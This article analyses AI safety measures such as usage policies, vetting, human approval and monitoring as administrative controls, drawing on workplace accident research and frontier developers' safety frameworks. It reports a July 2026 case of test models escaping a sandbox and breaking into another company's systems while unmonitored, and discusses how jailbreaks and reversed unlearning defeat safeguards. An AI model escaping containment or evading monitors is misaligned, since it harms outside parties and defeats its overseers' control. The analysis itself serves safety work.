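# Usage policies, access rules and human review as administrative controls in AI

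## What are administrative controls, and which AI safety measures count as such?

An administrative control is a measure that reduces risk only if people follow a rule, make a sound judgement or carry out a procedure. The term comes from occupational safety, where it covers training, job rotation, rest breaks and rules about who may go near a dangerous machine. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use similar measures when they write terms that forbid certain uses of their models, check who their customers are, ask a person to approve an AI system's actions in advance, and set procedures for their own staff. Safety engineers rank administrative controls near the bottom of protective measures because they depend heavily on people behaving as they should.

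### The hierarchy of controls

The ranking is called the "hierarchy of controls". A standard version comes from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* has five tiers. Elimination is the first choice, followed by substitution and then engineering controls. Administrative controls come fourth, and personal protective equipment (PPE) is the last resort.

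Galley's *What is the Hierarchy of Controls?* illustrates each tier of the hierarchy with an example from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, about a noisy compressor in a workshop. The employer can get rid of the compressor (elimination) or buy a quieter one (substitution). It can also shut the compressor in a separate room or surround it with sound-absorbing material. These are engineering controls, which are built into the system and work whether or not the people concerned cooperate. Rotating workers so that nobody spends a whole shift beside the noise is an administrative control. Finally, the employer can hand out ear protection, which is personal protective equipment.

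CDC explains that the top three tiers control exposure without much human interaction, while the bottom two need "significant and ongoing effort by workers and their supervisors". A sound-proofed room stays quiet on a night shift with a tired crew, but a rota fails the first time a short-staffed supervisor leaves someone where they are. Jensen (2007), in *Risk Reduction Strategies*, gives a similar example of workers who are tempted to climb across a moving conveyor. The employer can build a footbridge over it or put up signs telling people to walk around, and Jensen calls the signs less reliable.

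The list has no single inventor. Galley traces the idea to Carl Hansen's 1915 argument that engineers should take responsibility for the hazards their machines create, and credits the first formal version to the US National Safety Council in 1955. *A Deeper Look at the Hierarchy of Controls*, a page by the clothing manufacturer National Safety Apparel, appears to date that version to 1950. Both are trade accounts, so the exact year is uncertain. The 1970s are better documented. In 1973 William Haddon, a pioneer of injury research, published ten strategies based on the idea that injury is a transfer of energy to something that cannot withstand it. The first was to prevent the hazard from being created. W. G. Johnson's 1975 list began instead with limiting the energy, but Haddon's starting point won general acceptance, according to Jensen in *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*. Occupational Health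 & Safety's *The Administrative Hierarchy of Controls* describes an earlier version of the ranking in which engineering controls, rather than elimination, came first.

### The three-step version for products

NIOSH writes for employers. Product designers have a shorter list in *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Written for committees that draft safety standards, the guide says to reduce risk first through inherently safe design, then through guards and protective devices, and then through information for end users.

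Some of the guide's definitions carry over directly to AI. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Inherently safe design means changing a product's design or operating characteristics to eliminate hazards or reduce risks, which covers roughly the top two NIOSH tiers. Many engineers prefer the term "inherently safer design". The guide's warning that readers take "safe" as a promise of freedom from all risk supports that preference.

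ISO/IEC justify the order by how each kind of measure can fail. Protection built into the product is likely to keep working. Guards, even well-designed ones, "can fail or be violated", and information for use "might not be followed". ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003) had already given the same reason for machines in almost the same words. Guide 51 also prohibits manufacturers from using instructions as a substitute for the design measures and guards they should have applied.

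An AI developer is an employer to its staff, as in the NIOSH scheme, and a supplier to its customers, as in Guide 51. This difference affects how well it can enforce its rules. According to Guide 51, an employer can often control workplace risk through training, procedures and equipment that workers have to use, but this might not happen in a home or a public place. Managers can enforce the developer's rules for its own engineers. For a customer in another country, the developer relies on a contract, which the customer may have signed under a false name.

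### How weak is "weakest"?

Whether administrative controls are the weakest kind, as people often say, depends on the version of the hierarchy. The NIOSH version ranks them fourth of five, above protective equipment such as ear defenders and respirators. Jensen's later scheme has three priorities (eliminate the hazard, use engineering controls, use administrative methods) and includes protective equipment in the last, on the ground that a warning sign on a noisy room, training and ear protection achieve much more together than any one alone.

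Healthcare researchers have also simplified the NIOSH list to three tiers, with administrative controls alone in the last. Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, used that version to grade the actions recommended in 14 investigations of deaths and other serious incidents at an English mental health trust. Administrative controls made up 82% of the actions in the older style of investigation and 89% in the newer one. These shares show how readily an organisation turns to rules and reminders after an incident, but they don't measure how well those controls worked.

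Administrative controls rank below engineering controls as a class, but Occupational Health & Safety acknowledges that a well-designed administrative control will often work better than a poorly designed engineering one. It also proposes a ranking within the administrative tier. Warnings rank highest because a siren or a light is a physical signal that demands attention. Forms and checklists come next, followed by work practices such as limiting access to qualified people, written operating procedures and, last, training. A control ranks lower the less it changes the surroundings and the more effort it requires from people. By that reasoning, terms of use that customers accept once and never reopen belong low in the tier, and a rule that only vetted customers may use a model belongs higher. A prompt that interrupts someone to ask for approval resembles an active warning and has the same known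 defect, because people who see too many of them stop responding.

### A test for sorting AI measures

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses Guide 51 for AI, giving it priority over a more general risk standard because it deals specifically with harm to people. The paper groups measures against risk by whether they act on the training data, the model, the system around the model, or the wider ecosystem. That grouping is useful, but it does not separate measures that need people's cooperation from those that do not. A measure is administrative if the hazard gets through when the person concerned ignores, misjudges or evades the rule. An OSHA training sheet, *Hierarchy of Controls*, draws much the same distinction for workplaces, between controls that require a physical change and controls that require a worker or employer to do something.

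A usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy, is the developer's written statement of what customers may and may not do with a model. It is about as pure an administrative control as exists, because the policy itself does not stop a customer who ignores it. The developer may close the customer's account later if somebody notices.

An identity check, which banks call know-your-customer (KYC), is an administrative control used to establish who a customer is and decide whether to serve them. It can fail because an applicant lies and an employee believes the lie, or because an applicant with genuine papers has bad intentions.

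Human review means that a person examines an AI system's output or intended action, before or after it takes effect. Approval beforehand is often called "human-in-the-loop". It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Human approval is an administrative control, even when it is given through software, because it relies on the reviewer to act correctly. If an agent proposes to delete a database and the reviewer clicks "approve" by mistake, the database is deleted. Reviewers are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking.

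Staff procedures cover what a developer's employees should do, such as running a required test before launch, keeping a model's files off personal laptops, and reporting an incident within a day. A procedure fails if an employee doesn't follow it.

Release sign-off is a less obvious administrative control, because it involves senior people and heavy paperwork. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks that describe how they will assess and limit severe risks. A framework typically names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Before a release, somebody has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. They may rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.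 Sign-off is administrative because it depends on human judgment, and if executives misread the evidence, they can release an unsafe model. It remains administrative even when they are deciding whether to withhold the model, though withholding it would be elimination.

This last example exposes a difficulty in the test, because somebody also had to decide to enclose the compressor. In a sense every control begins with human judgement, so the test makes sense only for a control in operation. Once the compressor is enclosed, no one has to decide to enclose it again, whereas someone has to decide whether to sign off each new model and can get it wrong every time.

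The word "evade" raises a second difficulty. Users can defeat engineering controls too, as Guide 51 acknowledges. But they have to tamper with a guard to get past it, while they can get past a rule just by not obeying it. This difference matters less in a workshop, because a worker who breaks a safety rule is often the one who gets hurt and so has a reason to comply. Jensen includes "outrageous conduct" by people such as armed robbers and hijackers among his sources of hazard, but describes such situations as rare. Some AI measures, however, are meant to stop deliberate wrongdoers. Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for anticipating misuse of frontier systems immature, and add that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

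### Mixed cases

Many safeguards, including those in workplaces, have a built part and a human part. Before repairing a machine, a maintenance worker follows a lockout procedure, which usually means padlocking the power switch so that nobody can turn it on. Jensen classes lockout as an engineering strategy. The padlock fits that label, but the worker has to remember to attach it. Controls on access to machinery divide in the same way. OSHA's *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025) lists machine guards and interlocks as engineering controls, while CDC lists "limiting access to hazardous areas or machinery" as an administrative one. These classifications are consistent if the lock counts as an engineering control and the list of people who hold a key counts as an administrative one.

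An access tier limits a level of model capability or reduced safeguards to customers who meet set conditions. The software that turns away everyone else is an engineering control, but the decision about who gets in is an administrative one. A classifier is an automated filter that flags or blocks dangerous requests or outputs. Whether it counts as an engineering or administrative control depends on what happens after it is triggered.

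| Safeguard | Engineering part | Administrative part |
|---|---|---|
| Access tier | Software refuses accounts without permission | Staff decide which applicants get permission |
| Classifier that blocks | The filter stops the request | None at the moment of blocking |
| Classifier that flags | The filter raises an alert | A person reads the alert and acts on it, or does not |
| Identity check | Software compares a document with a photograph | Staff judge whether to serve the person |
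| Human approval of an agent | The agent cannot proceed until someone answers | The answer |

Splitting a safeguard this way makes it harder to mistake the strength of its better part for the strength of the whole. If an access tier has a lock that never fails, but its staff admit one in twenty dishonest applicants, those applicants get the model and a better lock would not stop them. When a classifier only flags, making it more accurate helps the person reading the alerts, but it cannot prevent harm while an alert sits unread over a weekend.

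Even careful writers can misapply these labels. Challinor and colleagues give a red-amber-green tool for escalating risk as an example of a design control, their term for an engineering control. If a clinician has to pick the colour and then act on it, the sorting test would class most of that tool as an administrative control.

### One hazard through all five tiers

If a model can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, that ability is the hazard, and the harm might be a break-in at a hospital.

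Elimination means not building the model or not releasing it, though not releasing it eliminates only part of the hazard. An unreleased model is still on the company's servers, where employees can use it and thieves might steal it. Withholding it eliminates the hazard as far as customers are concerned, but the company still relies on internal controls for the rest, and several of these are administrative.

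Substitution means offering a weaker model, such as one the developer trained without material on attack techniques. Jensen notes that the benefit of a substitute in general can range from substantial to minimal. Here it depends on how much of the ability is gone, and a model half as good at exploiting flaws may still be good enough for an attacker. Security teams that wanted the stronger model to find holes in their own software must also do without it.

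At the engineering tier, the developer can run the model in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot reach other machines, or put a blocking classifier between the model and its users. Neither measure depends on people behaving well, though either can fail. A sandbox also doesn't suit customers who want help with live systems, because the model has to connect to those systems.

Administrative controls include vetting applicants and setting terms of use, which might allow customers to attack only systems that they own or have permission to test. If the developer has turned off the classifier for approved customers, one who breaks those terms can still use the model's full capabilities.

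The potential victim's own defences, such as the hospital's firewall, backups and prompt security updates, correspond to protective equipment. Like a respirator, they work only if the person at risk has them and uses them properly. But the hospital is in a worse position than a worker. According to the CDC, employers must provide protective equipment when other controls cannot reduce exposure to a safe level. The hospital is not the developer's employee or necessarily even its customer, and it may learn that the model exists only after the attack.

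Where a defence falls in the hierarchy also depends on who has to act. Jensen counts making the thing at risk more resistant as an engineering strategy, such as building electronics that withstand power surges. Software that the manufacturer hardens against attack before release fits that description. An update that a busy administrator must remember to install is closer to protective equipment such as a helmet, which works only if someone puts it on. If we treat the flaw in the hospital's software as the hazard, rather than the model's ability to find it, repairing the flaw is elimination, the highest tier.

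How a developer releases a model determines which tiers of control it can still use. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run their own copy, without the developer's classifier or an account that the developer could close. Changes the developer made to the model before release may still offer some protection. The remaining protections are the licence terms, which are administrative, and whatever defences the hospital has.

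## Are administrative controls really weaker than technical ones?

Many people who use the hierarchy of controls take its order for granted. For *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact*, Ajslev, Møller and colleagues (2022) spent 107 days observing 12 well-regarded safety coordinators on Danish construction projects and classified the 280 measures that the coordinators got adopted. About 54% were administrative controls and 35% were engineering controls. They suggest that this mix may partly explain why construction has not become safer. But they assumed the ranking was correct and did not count injuries, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the engineering controls did more good. Testing the order requires comparing accidents with and without each kind of measure.

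### What the accident studies found

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies that did this. The reviewers searched up to July 2015 and narrowed 60,666 records to 100 studies, which tested 120 safety measures. Sixteen studies were randomised trials, and 30 were controlled before-and-after studies, which track a group that receives the measure alongside one that does not. The remaining 54 followed accident figures over time, and 24 of those had no comparison group. The reviewers rated 32% of the 120 evaluations as high quality and 42% as low.

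The studies report most results as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of injury when the measure is in place divided by the odds when it is not, so 1 means no difference and 0.5 means that the measure halved the odds. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the result does not rule out that the measure had no effect.

| Measure | Follow-up | Type of study | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
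| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | Controlled before-and-after | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | Randomised | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |
| Counselling and group discussion | Up to 1 year | Randomised | 0.67 (0.38–1.21) |
| Counselling and group discussion | 1–3 years | Controlled before-and-after | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) |
| Lectures and other teaching | Up to 1 year | Controlled before-and-after | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
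| Government inspection and enforcement | 1–3 years | Controlled before-and-after | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |
| Government inspection and enforcement | 1–3 years | Randomised | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) |

Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches do, especially when they work without a "decision-to-use" by the worker. They consider this consistent with the hierarchy, but how far it supports the ranking depends on how they classified the controls. Their "engineering controls" include elimination and substitution, so the figures cover the top three tiers together. Their "administrative controls" are only company policies and procedures, on which they found two studies and judged the evidence insufficient. They counted training, campaigns, coaching and enforcement separately. All of these reduce risk only if people act on them, so the evidence on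 administrative controls in the wider sense is much larger than two studies, though still patchy.

The most impressive result in the table, an odds ratio of 0.28, depends heavily on which injuries are counted. It combines two studies, one of safer disposal containers for hospital needles and one of safer box cutters for young shop workers. The container study contributed a ratio of 0.18, which covers only injuries involving the containers. Its ratio for all sharps injuries was 0.85, and using that figure would have brought the combined result much closer to 1.

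Comparisons within one trade make a better case for the ranking. In West Virginia, Bell followed logging companies that replaced some chainsaw work with feller-bunchers, machines that cut trees while the operator sits in a cab, away from the falling tree. Their odds ratio for injury was 0.27 (0.14–0.52) compared with the rest of the state's logging industry. Bell and Grushecky later evaluated a safety initiative for loggers in the same state, which provided eight hours of training for company representatives, site visits and incentives but left loggers working beside falling trees. Its odds ratio was 1.00 (0.44–2.27).

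Hospital needles allow an even closer comparison, because the hazard and type of remedy stay the same while the amount of human choice varies. Smollen and Whitby each studied hospitals that trained staff to use safety devices and then removed the old ones. Needlestick injuries fell to 20% and 49% of their earlier rates. Reddy and Emery studied a Texas hospital that introduced safety syringes but left the older devices available, and injuries fell only to 78%. These were different hospitals with different equipment, so choice may not account for the whole gap. Still, we would expect such a gap if an engineering control is weaker when people must choose to use it.

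Some evidence runs against ranking technical controls above administrative ones. Van der Molen and colleagues ran a randomised trial on hospital wards that tested safety needles and a one-hour session on how needle injuries happen. The odds ratio was 0.72 for the needles and 0.45 for the session. Both intervals included no effect, so the trial doesn't show that the session works better than the needles, but it doesn't support the ranking either. Dyreborg and colleagues pooled studies that followed injuries over time and found ratios of 0.55 for engineering controls that workers must activate and 0.58 for those that work automatically. These are nearly equal, although the reviewers read them as favouring the automatic kind.

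On balance, the evidence supports the ranking, with more of it coming from observational studies than from randomised trials. The average advantage of engineering controls seems hard to explain away entirely, but its size is uncertain, and there is less evidence after three years.

### Three objections from hospital safety

The best-argued case against the hierarchy comes from healthcare. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) examined 42 risk controls that teams in four UK hospitals planned between 2014 and 2016. The teams had learned to look for hazards before anyone was hurt, and worked on problems such as blood clots, sepsis and medication errors. The researchers used the NIOSH tiers to class 35 of the controls as administrative, six as engineering and one as substitution. The substitution was a standard pump to replace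 three different devices for preventing clots.

Liberati and colleagues suspect that this is because the ranking does not suit hospitals, not because hospitals are bad at controlling risk. The count can't show which explanation is right, because they did not measure whether any of the 42 controls worked. Their case depends on three objections, which the accident studies can help to test.

They object first that the categories lump together very different things. "Training" can mean a lecture or a realistic group simulation, yet the hierarchy gives both the same low rank. A Swedish study by Gregersen and colleagues, one of those in the 2022 review, bears this out. A telephone company tried four measures on different groups of its drivers, all of them administrative in the broad sense, and the researchers compared each group's accidents with a control group's:

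- A safety campaign with films, pamphlets and talks had an odds ratio of 1.39, though the interval (0.96–2.01) included no effect.
- A bonus that shrank with each accident had a ratio of 0.72.
- Nearly eight hours of practical driver training had a ratio of 0.60.
- Three one-hour discussions among small groups of drivers, with a promise from the company to follow up their suggestions, had a ratio of 0.53.

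Knowing that a measure was administrative would have barely helped predict which of these results it would produce. The bonus also gave drivers a reason to hide accidents, so its figure may overstate its effect. Engineering controls also varied in effectiveness. When Schoenfisch and colleagues studied mobile lifting equipment for moving patients, the injury rate fell to 56% of its earlier level at a community hospital but did not fall at a medical centre.

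Sorting controls into classes is also unreliable. Two of the hospital researchers, working independently, agreed on 85.7% of the controls before discussing the rest. They counted prescribing software as an engineering control because it holds back a prescription until a pharmacist has checked it, although the check itself is a human judgement. Ajslev and colleagues counted written procedures for crane work, and requests that workers clear materials from walkways, as engineering controls. The objection therefore holds against using the rank to predict how a single measure will perform, but it is weaker against the claim that one class does better on average.

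The second objection is that a control can work only if it addresses the cause of the hazard. Liberati and colleagues give the example of staff who do not know how to carry out a clinical procedure. Training may help them more than any change to the equipment would.

This objection is fairly strong because it offers another explanation for the averages. Dyreborg and colleagues found that measures did better when they were based on good evidence about what caused a particular injury. Engineering controls usually target a particular injury, as safety needles do, while training programmes often try to prevent every kind of accident at once. Some of the advantage of engineering controls may therefore come from their specific targets, and a rule with an equally specific target might share it. However, the needle comparison suggests that targeting does not explain the whole advantage, since the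 hazard was the same in all those hospitals and the effect was still smaller where staff could keep using the old device.

The third objection is that the hierarchy ignores implementation, which for Liberati and colleagues includes support from managers and whether influential clinicians back the change. Bull's study of eye protection supports this objection, even though NIOSH ranks personal protective equipment as the least effective type of control. A Norwegian metalworking company made eye protection compulsory, gave workers two warnings and then dismissed those who still refused. After the company introduced this rule and penalty, eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours and stayed low for ten years. Bull had no comparison group, but a fall of 93% is hard to attribute to chance.

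Equipment can also fail without the same effort. Few staff used the mobile lifts in the study by Schoenfisch and colleagues, and the reviewers suspected that some of the apparent benefit came from a new policy that discouraged wards from reporting injuries. Bulzacchelli and colleagues examined the US standard on lockout, the padlocking of machines before repair. They found no clear effect on deaths in manufacturing (odds ratio 1.05, 0.87–1.27) and gave poor compliance as a possible reason.

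A measure's rank partly describes how much implementation it will need, and for how long, so the importance of implementation is not a reason to dismiss rank. A hospital has to remove its old needles only once, whereas the metalworking company had to keep enforcing its rule for as long as it wanted the benefit. Martin and colleagues reported that back injuries declined while a hospital was introducing a programme for handling patients, but the improvement weakened afterwards as funds and interest dwindled.

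The Danish fieldwork gives little support to the usual assumption that stronger controls are harder to introduce. Builders and managers turned down 71 of the coordinators' proposals, and figures from Ajslev and colleagues imply that attempts to introduce engineering and administrative controls each failed about a fifth of the time. This is weak evidence, because the coordinators may not have proposed expensive ideas that they expected to be rejected. But it suggests that organisations could adopt more engineering controls if somebody asked for them.

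### Does the ranking carry over to AI?

Frontier AI differs from a workshop in two ways that affect this comparison. One makes some administrative controls even weaker, and the other weakens the technical measures that should be stronger.

The first difference is that some of the people involved want to cause the harm. Someone who wants to misuse a model will look for gaps in the developer's rules and change tactics when an attempt fails, whereas a hazardous chemical does not adapt to safety rules. Bull's metalworkers risked their jobs and their eyesight by disobeying, but a person planning a cyberattack may risk little more than losing an account.

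This does not weaken all administrative controls equally, because they depend on different people. A usage policy relies on potential wrongdoers to comply, whereas vetting depends mainly on the developer's staff, whom a wrongdoer has to deceive.

One of the two studies that Dyreborg and colleagues classed as administrative involved deliberate wrongdoers. Casteel and colleagues studied small liquor stores that joined a crime-prevention programme, which included safer cash handling, better lighting and signs. Robbery and shoplifting were lower in participating stores than in others, and lower still in those that followed more of the recommendations. The shopkeepers, not the robbers, had to comply. The result needs some caution because lighting is a physical change and a randomised trial of a similar programme by Peek and colleagues found no clear effect (odds ratio 0.88, 0.67–1.17). Still,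 it gives some reason to think that procedures can help against hostile people when someone else carries them out.

Engineering controls also weaken when people adapt to them. A machine guard mostly has to stop tired or hurried workers, and it can do so for years. A filter on an AI model has to withstand people who keep trying until something works and can then share what they learned with everyone else who uses the model. Built-in protection is therefore much less certain to keep working on an AI model than on a workshop machine.

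The second difference is that the higher tiers are immature in AI. Ziosi and colleagues try to arrange AI safeguards in Guide 51's order and have difficulty at each technical level.

Short of not building or releasing a model, the closest thing to inherently safer design is to stop it from learning dangerous material. Developers can filter the training data, but this is expensive and error-prone because the data come in many languages and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. Ziosi and colleagues point to early evidence that filtering may produce models that robustly lack knowledge in complex fields such as science and engineering, but does not reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language. If so, filtering is better suited to severe risks, since help with a biological weapon requires specialist knowledge.

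Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge after training, a technique called machine unlearning. Existing methods suppress the unwanted ability in most situations, but determined users can restore it. Unlearning is therefore less permanent than replacing a toxic solvent in a factory, and a developer that relies on it may release a model because its risk has been reduced, only for users to reverse that reduction.

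Safeguards that train a model to refuse harmful requests have a similar weakness. Zou and colleagues reported in 2025 that participants in a public competition had recorded more than 60,000 successful attacks on commercial models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Breaking these safeguards was therefore not rare at the time, but the total gives little indication of how often an attack succeeds because it excludes failures. Filters outside the model can both let harmful requests through and block legitimate ones, and Ziosi and colleagues expect them to become outdated as models and their uses change.

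They conclude that the uneven results of data filtering cast doubt on choosing AI safeguards in advance by their expected effectiveness. This is a serious problem for the hierarchy, which is meant to let people make that choice before they have accident figures. However, the doubt is stronger for some uses of the ranking than for others.

The workplace evidence probably carries over quite well to honest mistakes. If an AI agent has no permission to delete a database, a distracted reviewer can't approve the deletion by accident, just as a nurse can't use an old needle that is no longer in the cupboard. This case has no adversary and a simple technical control, so the usual order should hold.

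The order of controls is much less clear for deliberate misuse. Withholding a dangerous model from customers still ranks above guarding it. Below that, a careful decision about who gets access could be stronger or weaker than a filter that people regularly defeat. We cannot tell which from the accident studies, and Ziosi and colleagues do not compare the two.

A developer can use both kinds of control, and some of the better results in the 2022 review came from combining them. Gershon and colleagues, for example, reported an odds ratio of 0.29 for needlestick injuries at a hospital that introduced safety devices and a new disposal system together with administrative controls. The reduction lasted through six years of follow-up.

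In AI, a particular reason to combine administrative and technical controls is that administrative controls can limit how many chances a user gets to beat a filter. Suppose that a filter stops 90% of harmful requests and that each attempt is independent of the last. A user who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one request through. If staff review the blocked requests and close the account after the third attempt, that chance falls to 27%. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures, and this makes early closure even more valuable. The closure also has to last, since a user who can open another account under a false name gets three more attempts.

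## How heavily do frontier developers' safety frameworks rely on them?

Frontier developers' safety frameworks already combine technical and administrative controls. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared frameworks from twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

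METR found nine elements that recur across developers' safety frameworks. The table's last column separates barriers, which stand between a dangerous model and harm, from decisions about when to add, test or change them.

| Element | Frameworks (of 12) | Barrier or decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | Barrier |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Barrier |
| Internal and external oversight | 12 | Decision |
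| Updating the framework | 12 | Decision |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Decision |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Decision |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Decision |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Decision |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Decision |

Everything in the table is a human procedure except securing the weights (a model's trained parameters) and safeguarding released models. The table somewhat overstates how heavily the frameworks rely on procedures, because documents about managing risk mostly describe management.

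The halting conditions matter most because they determine whether a hazard is eliminated. Nine companies commit to withholding a model if dangerous abilities appear before the protections are ready. But the model stays unreleased only if staff notice those abilities, agree on what they mean and accept the commercial loss. METR found no conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI.

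### Sorting the safeguards

To compare the barriers, we can again ask whether each safeguard fails when somebody ignores, misjudges or evades a rule. If it does, it is an administrative control; otherwise, it is an engineering control. A safeguard that removes or reduces a dangerous ability counts as design, and one that needs both software and a person counts as mixed.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists six safeguards: safety training, monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak patching, user verification and bug bounties. Safety training is an engineering control because it teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, which it can do with nobody on duty. Monitoring combines engineering and administrative controls, since software raises alerts that people have to read. Account moderation is mixed for a similar reason. Jailbreak patching, which closes gaps that let users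 past a model's refusals, is also mixed because a patch can work unattended but somebody has to find and fix each new gap. User verification is administrative, like other identity checks. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, are also administrative because they depend on people to look for weaknesses, report them and get the developer to act.

Other developers' lists need the same treatment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, has one section on safety mitigations and another on the security of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers safeguards against Anthropic's own models misbehaving inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection: model alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends), sandboxing, blocking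 safeguards and monitoring.

| List | Engineering | Mixed | Administrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, released models | 1: safety training | 3: monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak patching | 2: user verification, bug bounties |
| OpenAI, governance framework, released models | 0 | 3: threat-intelligence monitoring, classifiers, automated detection | 3: human review, investigations, consulting experts |
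| OpenAI, governance framework, unreleased models | 4: encryption, multi-factor authentication, rate limits, sandboxing | 6: monitoring of weights, logging, physical access controls, limits on who can query a model, monitoring of those queries, monitoring for insider threats | 5: approval by several people, inspections, reviews of permissions, staff screening, staff training |
| Anthropic, internal use | 3: sandboxing in training and tests, sandboxing in everyday use, blocking classifiers | 2: after-the-fact monitoring, weight security | 1: code review |
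| OpenAI, four layers | 3: alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards | 1: monitoring | 0 |

Of the 37 entries, 11 are engineering, 15 are mixed and 11 are administrative, so about 70% need a person to do something. OpenAI's lists overlap, so there are fewer than 37 distinct safeguards. None of the entries is a design control. Some of these companies may well filter dangerous material out of their training data, but none of the lists includes it.

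Some of the sorting is debatable. Safety training could count as design in Guide 51's sense because it changes the model itself, but the dangerous ability remains in the model and users can sometimes access it. If safety training does count as design, DeepMind's safety training and OpenAI's alignment layer would move into the empty design column.

Account moderation is the other case that is hard to classify. According to SC Media, OpenAI enforces its rules with both automated and human review, and considers how severe the activity is and whether the user has done it before. Account moderation is closer to an engineering control if software closes most accounts without help, and is an administrative control if staff decide most cases. The label "mixed" covers both possibilities, so we learn little from it about who decides.

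Anthropic's list puts code review under "blocking interventions", next to sandboxes and classifiers, which shows how easily the classes blur inside a company. Code review does block a change until a reviewer accepts it, but like any human approval, it is only as reliable as the reviewer's decision.

The counts do not measure how much protection each item gives, so a bug bounty counts as much as a sandbox. They also depend on how finely a company divides its work. OpenAI lists human review and investigations separately, while DeepMind's single word "monitoring" might include both. A list made up entirely of engineering safeguards can also be thin. In the xAI framework that METR quotes, the company reported that its models were below a human professional at offensive cyber tasks and that it relied on its "basic refusal policy" to prevent misuse for cyberattacks. That counts as one engineering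 safeguard and no administrative ones, which does not make it stronger than DeepMind's six.

### One company, two different balances

OpenAI lists very different safeguards for released models in its governance framework and its four-layer account. In the framework, it promises "appropriate" safety mitigations but names no barrier that stops a user. The measures it lists are ways to find out whether more mitigations are needed, such as human review and investigations. The four-layer account consists almost entirely of barriers. The safeguards probably did not change that much between the two documents. OpenAI is using the framework to show regulators that it has a process, and the four-layer account to show the public that it has defences.

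The four-layer account is still useful as a developer's own description of the balance, because OpenAI arranges it by stage. During research, OpenAI mainly contains models in sandboxes. When staff begin to use a model internally, OpenAI focuses on testing its alignment and watching its behaviour closely. After release, OpenAI adds protection against misuse by customers. The shift away from sandboxing is hard to avoid, since a sandboxed model is of limited use. But it means that OpenAI relies more on monitoring, the layer that most often ends with a person reading an alert, just as the model gains access to more systems.

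OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with influence operations, in which somebody uses a model to manipulate public opinion. This seems right, because a single persuasive paragraph looks much like any other, and the harm comes from a campaign of thousands of them. A test before release would not find the campaign, because it does not exist yet.

### The decisions behind the barriers

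A company applies each safeguard only after deciding that a model needs it, so a company that underestimates a model may leave an effective safeguard switched off.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI has since introduced classifiers that check every token (the small units of text in which a model reads and writes) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. They add roughly 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI now requires them whenever it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at or above a set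 level of capability. The added cost might lead someone to decide that a particular model does not need monitoring, and a fixed requirement leaves less room for that decision.

Most frameworks base the decision on a capability threshold, but the thresholds METR quotes leave a lot to interpretation. Anthropic's 2025 framework had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's equivalent for biological and chemical threats is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Careful experts could disagree about whether the same test results show "meaningful" assistance. Amazon promises that when a model crosses a threshold, the development team will apply "appropriate safeguards", which requires a further judgement about which safeguards are appropriate.

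xAI and Magic rely more on numbers. xAI's criterion for releasing a model is that it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. For honesty, it uses a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, and the limit is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2. A numerical limit removes the argument over whether a model has passed. It does not ensure that the limit is any good, since a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass this one.

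Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a task it is capable of doing because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools. For this reason, seven frameworks commit developers to drawing out a model's full abilities. The xAI and Magic frameworks are not among the seven, although METR singles them out for their emphasis on quantitative benchmarks.

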